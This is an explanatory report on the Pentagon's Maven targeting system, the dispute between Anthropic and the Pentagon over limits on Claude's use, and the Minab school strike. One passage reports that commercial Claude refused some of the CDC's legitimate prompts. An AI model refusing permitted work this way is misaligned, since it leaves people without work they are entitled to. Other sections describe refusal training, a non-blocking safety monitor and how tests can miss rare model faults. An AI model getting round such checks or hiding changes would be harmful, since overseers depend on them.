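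Counts of Maven's users vary. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Congress in 2024 that the system had "tens of thousands" of users, while urging lawmakers to provide more money. Tom's Hardware repeats a later count of just over 20,000, four times the number in March 2024, which implies only about 5,000 users that month. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 since the start of the Iran war (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Because accounts are easy to open, a count of recent users is a better measure of how much people rely on the system. The Marine Corps said in August 2026 that about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the previous month.

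### From a detection to a strike

Stanley demonstrated the workflow in March 2026, and Palantir has shown parts of it at public events. Both want the system to be used more widely, so their demonstrations show how it should work, which may differ from how it works when an operations centre is busy.

If the target is the mobile launcher from the first section, Maven first collects data. Palantir says it can take in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. It puts them on one map, where users can switch each type of data on or off. This keeps the map readable, but an officer may miss important data that somebody else has switched off.

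Image-recognition software then marks possible targets with yellow boxes. Blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike areas. An analyst who agrees that a yellow box contains the launcher nominates it with a few clicks, which Stanley described as "left click, right click, left click". The software then records a detection and moves it into a workflow for other staff to act on.

The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which aircraft or other platform should attack the launcher and with what munition. The staff compare several courses of action and choose one. In the narration quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Stanley goes directly from that choice to "actioning" the target, without describing the legal review or the commander's approval. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people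 remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Outsiders cannot tell from this statement what the approving officer sees or how long the check takes.

After the strike, users can track the outcome in the same interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Stanley said the process used to take hours, and DefenseScoop reports that the time from detection to attack is now minutes or less. Much of that saving probably comes from staff no longer retyping coordinates between systems, which does little harm to the decision. Published figures do not separate this from any time saved on checking the target, which could do a great deal of harm.

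### What each part of the software does

The Maven Smart System combines image classifiers, Palantir's own software and a language model, which do different jobs but appear to a commander as one product. The classifiers draw the yellow boxes. A box means only that a shape resembles something in the classifiers' millions of training images. The classifiers cannot determine whether a building that looks like a barracks became a clinic last year.

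Palantir's software connects the feeds, draws the map, moves each nomination from one desk to the next and ranks the possible weapons. It can go wrong even when the classifier is right, for example by showing a week-old position as current. Units also change the software themselves. Stanley said the operational community takes the process and "reconstructs" it, and Army instructors are developing a course in which soldiers learn to build tools on Maven with little or no programming, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army). A unit can therefore fix a clumsy procedure without waiting for a contractor, but a test of the standard software will not cover tools that units add later.

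The language model works with text. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters report, says Maven used Anthropic's Claude model, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace (see the next section). Officials say people use Maven to process about six million pages of text a day, but they don't say how many of those pages a language model reads. The platform doesn't depend on Claude in particular. A Marine colonel said in March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*), and thousands of Marines were using the system that summer. Replacing the language model would not, however, fix a classifier that mistakes fuel tankers for launchers.

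### How well it works

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures for Maven, which came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions, such as snow. These figures are rough because the published account did not include the number of images, the software version or the false alarm rate.

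A classifier that is less accurate than a human analyst can still be useful if it processes many more images. If 100 tanks are spread evenly across a large set of images and the analysts have time for a tenth of it, they will see ten tanks and recognise eight or nine. The software can go through the whole set and find 60. On those figures, it makes sense to let the software choose which images a person looks at first, but it would be reckless to accept its labels without checking them, especially in winter.

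The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy rate, although Maven's use has grown enormously since then. The classifiers may have improved a great deal, but outsiders cannot tell, so the 2024 numbers are not a reliable guide to the system that US forces used against Iran.

In a 2024 case study, CSET reported that the same corps, using Maven in its exercises, needed roughly 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

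That is a hundredfold difference, but a case study cannot show how much of it was due to Maven. Communications and sensors improved in the two decades between the invasion and the exercises, and the corps had practised with the software for years. An exercise is also easier than a war, because the planners know what is on the range and there are no civilians on it. Most importantly, the comparison measures how many targets the staff handled, not how many of them were the right targets.

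NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If a cell of 20 people had to check them all, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Nobody has said that a headquarters works this way, and staff can discard many recommendations at a glance. But at that rate the software can find targets faster than people can properly examine them, so human review becomes the limit on a targeting campaign.

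Officials mostly point to the Iran war as proof that Maven works. They say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley also gave it part of the credit for the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. These totals are good evidence that the system can handle a heavy workload in wartime, but they are close to worthless as evidence of accuracy, because a strike on the wrong building would also count. (Maven's possible part in the strike on a school at Minab has its own section.) The totals also don't show how many targets the same forces would have struck without Maven.

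### Contracts and the memorandum of March 2026

The money has grown quickly, though most of the published sums are upper limits or requests:

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year Maven contract | Up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | Higher ceiling for Maven, through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| July 2025 | Army agreement for Palantir products, open to other Pentagon agencies | Up to $10 billion over ten years |
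| 2026 | Budget request to widen access to Maven in fiscal year 2027 | More than $1.5 billion |

The 2024 contract was supposed to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A contract's ceiling is the most the government may order under it. The Army describes its $10 billion ceiling as a maximum with no commitment to spend, according to *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (Observer, 2026). The sums in the table overlap because Maven orders are moving to the Army agreement, so their total would be meaningless.

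On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), his memorandum also made "AI-enabled decision-making" the "cornerstone" of the strategy for CJADC2, the plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers. Program-of-record status would give Maven a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan; until then it had to rely on less predictable funding.

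Feinberg attached almost two dozen tasks. NGA had 30 days to hand over administration and oversight of the system to the Pentagon's AI office. Future contracts would go through the Army. The research and engineering directorate, which oversees the AI office, would also take over from NGA in authorizing Maven to run on military networks, so the people responsible for spreading Maven quickly would also judge whether it was safe to connect. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that, given the rush, there were probably "a lot of flaws" on the security side, but did not identify any.

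Feinberg argued that the new status would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the CSET case study, thought the change was useful as a signal to the armed services to start paying for training and maintenance. She also warned that Maven had grown so fast partly because it had little formal structure, and that the new rules might stop the experimentation that made it popular. Both points are plausible, because a tool with 100,000 users needs proper training and testing, and these will slow down some of the people who improved it.

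### Whether the Pentagon met its deadline

No public document confirms that Maven became a program of record by the deadline of 30 September 2026. Eight days before the deadline, Harper reported on speeches about Maven by Mazol and Stanley and still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. In *Palantir Technologies*, a brief stock-market article of 8 October, Prior (2026) states that the Pentagon had made the designation but cites no document or official. As of 23 November, DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page of coverage had no headline announcing the designation.

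The Pentagon may have completed the change without saying so, or it may have postponed it. Feinberg allowed the research directorate to adjust the timetable if a task would disrupt the delivery of Maven to troops. The money he wanted had not arrived. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence budget by 10 November, and the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a defence-technology newsletter.

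Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer with long experience in special operations, became Maven's programme director in the summer of 2026. She officially works with the services to expand Maven and integrate it into their forces. Sources told DefenseScoop that she is also steering work on a possible office that would combine Maven with the Edge Data Mesh, another of the AI office's CJADC2 projects (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). In August, a Pentagon official said only that the department was still evaluating its options. So far, no one has publicly credited her with changes to the software or to how staff approve targets.

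Access to Maven did widen during Solsbury's first months. Since August 2025, the Marine Corps had limited its licence to certain units and one secret-level network. From 1 October 2026, all its commands, including the reserves, can use Maven on any network they have permission to use. Terrill does not say whether Solsbury was involved in the agreement.

### NATO's version

NATO bought a version called MSS NATO in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from when it defined the requirement, whereas its equipment purchases often take years. It planned to start using the system within 30 days.

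A common platform could make it easier for American and European staffs to work from the same operational picture, but each country still decides which intelligence to release to its allies. NATO has not published accuracy figures for its version of Maven, and the American results may not apply to a headquarters with different data, staff and approval rules.

### Adviser or command system

People who work with Maven disagree about whether it is a command and control system. Some say it informs commanders by showing them the battlefield and suggesting targets, while commanders make decisions and issue orders elsewhere. Others say it is a command and control system because staff plan, decide and direct operations inside it.

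The former senior defence official called these "two fundamentally different things". The official thought program-of-record status could push headquarters from using Maven only to produce candidates for people to review toward doing their targeting in the system. The official also rejected the idea that AI was running the war in Iran, and thought Stanley's demonstration had misled viewers into believing it. Transportation Command describes Maven as one of several tools.

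The armed services mostly no longer make the distinction. The Marine Corps called Maven a "command and control (C2) platform" in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The Corps has also replaced its manual procedure for situation reports, which tell headquarters where units are and what is happening, with an application inside Maven. For 2027, Pentagon budget officials want to bring command software together on "a single pane of glass", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Feinberg also wrote that the new status would give commanders the C2 they need.

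On this evidence, Maven is already part of the American command system. A commander who receives situation reports, candidate targets and proposed plans through one program depends on it even if the final order goes out by radio. It is still unclear whether Maven will become the main platform for all the services. Feinberg asked for a plan that would consider putting it permanently under a CJADC2 office, and the Pentagon declined to say whether Maven would be the centrepiece.

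How much checking Maven needs depends partly on what other sources a headquarters has. If an intelligence display fails, staff can compare those sources. Replacing an older system with Maven simplifies the work, but it also removes a place where an officer might notice that Maven is wrong.

### One supplier and little public information

The former official warned that the Pentagon would be locked in to Palantir for a decade if Maven became the platform on which everything else runs. Training, habits and the tools that units have built would make it expensive to leave. Public statements do not make clear how much of Maven the government owns. Terrill describes it as a government-owned platform that Palantir developed, whereas Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", meaning software that customers pay to use. In a dispute, the government could hire another company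 to maintain the code if it owned it, but might have to start again if it were only renting a service.

Palantir's defenders can point out, as Probasco does, that people like the product. They can add that officers who no longer have to switch between systems have good reason to like it. Combining 75 existing Palantir contracts in one Army agreement may also save money and time. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants closer scrutiny of the company's political connections, including its chairman Peter Thiel's ties to the vice president. She did not present evidence that these connections won Palantir the Maven work.

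The concern about competition grew in August 2026, when Feinberg sent a memo directing officials to spend up to $244 million on Palantir's services by the end of March 2027. He praised the company's work on delays in munitions production but did not name a contract or programme. Burger's colleague Greg Williams called the memo "alarming" because it mentioned no requirement for competition, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* (2026). A Pentagon official replied that the department routinely issues such planning memos for many companies, but did not immediately say how many or which ones.

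Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle. DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the transition might disrupt their use of Maven. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they expected no problems. The others declined to comment, gave general answers or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon.

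Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew that snow halves a classifier's detection rate would move when it snowed. But the former official found the Pentagon's explanation hard to accept while Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran every day. The Pentagon could publish how it tests Maven, how often officers reject its recommendations and who investigates its errors, without revealing where the system is weakest.

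## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic, a US company, develops Claude, the language model that Maven used until 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

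### From classified work to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses (Amodei, 2026).

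Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and from December Amodei exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

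Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a security risk and as essential to national security, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

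President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

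### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
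| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a petition for rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Lin applied a law that defines the risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The government relied entirely on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government did not rebut this. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model and instead cited a lack of trust.

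Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they were still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic in March and were discussing its Mythos model, which finds software vulnerabilities, in April. The April talks are weaker evidence than the emails, because an agency could reasonably use a model to look for flaws in code and still not want to depend on it during a strike. The government did not give Lin this explanation.

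In Washington, the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the other law as not requiring a bad motive. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but thought the law depended on what the company did. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim about manipulation after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's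 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reading is very broad because every AI developer trains its own models and supplies the updates. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic made this objection when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a powerful threat against any supplier that wants limits in its contract. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three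 major cases since 2018. By mid-November, the court had not said whether it would.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He added that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are far broader than the two refusals Lin found in the record, and they are hard to reconcile with Claude's earlier use in Maven.

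### Anthropic's case: the models are not ready

Amodei's best argument is that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that a supplier should not knowingly sell a product for a job it can't do safely. He doesn't oppose autonomous weapons in principle and has written that they may prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but says it did not accept.

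The available evidence mostly supports him. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that, in a simplified test by the evaluation company Vals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked a primary school in Minab, Iran, as a military target in 69% of trials. The test used a commercial model in a simulation, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a purpose-built system would err. Still, the result weakens the case for removing the human check soon.

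Anthropic's argument that models are too unreliable to choose targets alone also counts against using them to recommend targets to an officer, which Anthropic was willing to allow. Suppose a model gets 5 targets in 100 wrong. If the officer catches four of the errors, one remains, but if the officer is rushed and catches only one, four remain, and the result is nearly as bad as full autonomy. Anthropic's limit therefore protects civilians only to the extent that people check the model's recommendations, and its contract did not set any standard for checking.

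Amodei's argument about surveillance is mostly that the law has not caught up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI model could assemble millions of these records into a detailed picture of each person's life. This would be harmful even if the model worked perfectly, so better models would not resolve the objection.

### The Pentagon's case: law should set the limits

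The Pentagon answers that Congress, the courts and the elected president decide what the armed forces may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the point more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

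As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any wider role in operations. But Michael has a good point about that case, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's answer, and voters cannot remove the executive who refuses. Limits set by suppliers are also less stable than they look, as Anthropic had already negotiated away most of its own.

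But the argument depends on there being law to apply, and very little law deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a directive that the Pentagon wrote, can rewrite and can waive. "Any lawful use" therefore lets the Pentagon set most of its own limits on these weapons, within the general law of armed conflict. The appeal to law is more convincing on surveillance, where statutes and the Fourth Amendment set more limits, although they leave the gap for purchased data.

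The Pentagon also denied wanting either disputed use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. He and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. If buying location data in bulk does not count as surveillance, Parnell's statement is accurate but does not address Amodei's worry.

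The principle of elected control also doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed a blacklist. Amodei accepted, and Lin ruled, that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. If it had ended the contract without blacklisting the company, elected officials would have kept all their authority over the use of force.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the same day that Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the only substantial contract text that any of the three companies appears to have made public. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not require a human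 in the loop, so the clause may rarely apply.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies of the time, so its limits would still apply if either changed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examine that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* The published text only partly supports it. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy". The Pentagon could plausibly read that as its policy at any given time, and Trump has since ordered a revision of the directive.

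The surveillance terms are stronger. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement. These terms address the gap Amodei had complained about. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could exempt data on Americans that analysts collect by accident, but the Pentagon accepted a specific limit days after it said that no supplier could set one.

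OpenAI also relies on how it delivers the model. It runs the model in the cloud rather than on drones or other equipment in the field, keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could receive targets from a model in a distant data centre.

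On paper, this gives OpenAI more continuing influence than Anthropic had. Michael's memorandum described a supplier that could interfere during an operation. A company that runs and updates the software around its model seems to fit that description better than one that hands over a finished copy. OpenAI does not say whether its safety software can block a request or only flag it. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

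Google and xAI do not appear to have published their terms. Hegseth's memorandum requires the "any lawful use" clause in new contracts, so both have presumably accepted some version of it, perhaps with additions like OpenAI's. More than 100 Google employees wrote to the company in February asking for limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026), but their letter is not evidence that Google's contract has any.

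### What a supplier can build in, and what it can see

One way a developer can limit a model is to reward it during training for refusing certain requests until it does so consistently. The model then keeps this behavior wherever it is deployed. The method is imprecise. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the Washington judges counted past refusals against the company.

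Developers can also run a second program that reads a model's requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. The commercial version of Claude has such safeguards. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave prompts a risk score. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

That left the usage policy, which Lin called a purely contractual limit. The appeals judges seemed to disagree when they wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be correct. Training can make Claude refuse an explicit request to operate an autonomous weapon, but the policy depends on whether a person approves each attack, which the model usually can't detect. For example, an analyst might send Claude a picture and ask which of six vehicles is a missile launcher, but a program that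 fires at whatever Claude picks could send the same picture and question.

Anthropic sees very little of Claude's use after delivery, because the Pentagon or its contractor runs a fixed copy on a network that the company cannot enter. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the copy or switch it off. To alter Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

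Those tests reduce the risk of hidden changes but cannot remove it. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and testers try 1,000 prompts, they have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. This is the best technical argument for the Pentagon's suspicion, though it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the hearing in May.

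So a contractual limit on a classified network depends mainly on the customer's own people to enforce it. It can give a military lawyer a written reason to stop a project, and it makes a violation a breach of contract. But if officers ignore it, the supplier will probably find out only from a leak or a business partner. An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael later cited the question as evidence of the company's hostility, which may make other suppliers hesitate to ask.

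A supplier that discovers a breach can end the contract. The military could still run the copy it has, at least technically, so the main penalty is losing the next version. That loss matters because models go out of date within months, but it would not stop an operation already under way.

### Replacing Claude inside a working system

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In June officials were testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,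 2026).

Connecting a different model can be quick, but finding out what else has changed takes longer. Engineers usually write a system's instructions to suit one model's behavior, and other programs may depend on the exact form of its answers. Suppose the old model marked doubtful reports "unconfirmed" and a filter kept reports with that word off the target list. If the new model writes "possible" instead, the filter lets those reports onto the list. Neither model has made a mistake, and testing the new model alone would not reveal the problem. Staff have to run the whole system on old cases, compare the results and learn where the new model tends to go wrong. Contractors that built Claude into their own products must do the same.

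Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had written the memorandum that justified Anthropic's designation, so he had a strong interest in calling the change a success, and neither popularity nor speed shows which model makes fewer errors. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparison of the models' accuracy on its own tasks. One official told Vincent that work that took him four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. He mostly blamed GenAI.mil's lack of features, such as the ability to build agents, so his complaint isn't good evidence about the models either.

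Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whichever company made it. Having several suppliers protects commanders if one company fails or falls behind, but it also weakens each supplier's limits, because the Pentagon can give the work to a competitor that asks for fewer. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses, but only a rule that binds the Pentagon itself could keep other companies' models out of them.

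## The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, had used the Maven Smart System to help choose its first targets.

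Almost everything known about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials, and several later articles only repeat Bloomberg's findings. But independent reporting by CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post also points to old intelligence about the site. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the Tomahawk, but Iran has no Tomahawks.

### The attack and the number of dead

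The governor of Hormozgan province said the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Washington Post reporters interviewed Abdollah Karyanipak, who had gone to the school to collect his two sons after a phone call, for *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. He said he arrived at about 11:20, was waiting outside when the first missile hit, and heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later. Both boys died. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview.

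Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes three hits in a slower sequence. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. The timing matters because somebody might have had a chance to reconsider the attack if several minutes passed between missiles, but not if they arrived seconds apart.

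Death tolls also differ. In the first weeks, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. In early April, Minab's general prosecutor announced the most detailed count, 156 dead: 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

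News organisations even disagree about the death toll Iranian state media later gave. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, puts it at 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News, gives 168 as the total. According to the same report, a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two US strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's total, so the mission may have adopted his count. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, but there is no final independent count.

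### How the school stayed on the target list

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep its record current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site's record was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

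In 2013 the school building was still part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrances. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The database continued to classify the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

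At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database, officials told Bloomberg. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected its entry, The Decoder reports. An officer who opened the official record in 2026 would therefore have seen the building listed as a Guard facility, with no mention of the changes.

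The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. The prompts apparently concerned the age of the intelligence, and there is no report that any of them mentioned a school.

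Commanders were in a hurry because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express, drawing mainly on Bloomberg, adds that the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

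The Guard's naval arm was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists, including checking that each target served the operation's aims, used to take hours. People involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

People still had to approve the result. In US practice, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders review a target, and a three-star commander usually signs off. Who approved this target is not public. Confidence in its military classification remained high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. If each reviewer started from the same record, their agreement added little evidence that the record was correct (a later section covers why reviewers can share an error). A lawyer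 whose file describes a school as a naval facility will judge it a lawful target, because the legal reasoning is correct for the building described.

Other checks might have exposed the mistake. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out. Reviewers would also have looked at the site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. If something had looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare new images with old ones, but it is not known whether anyone did.

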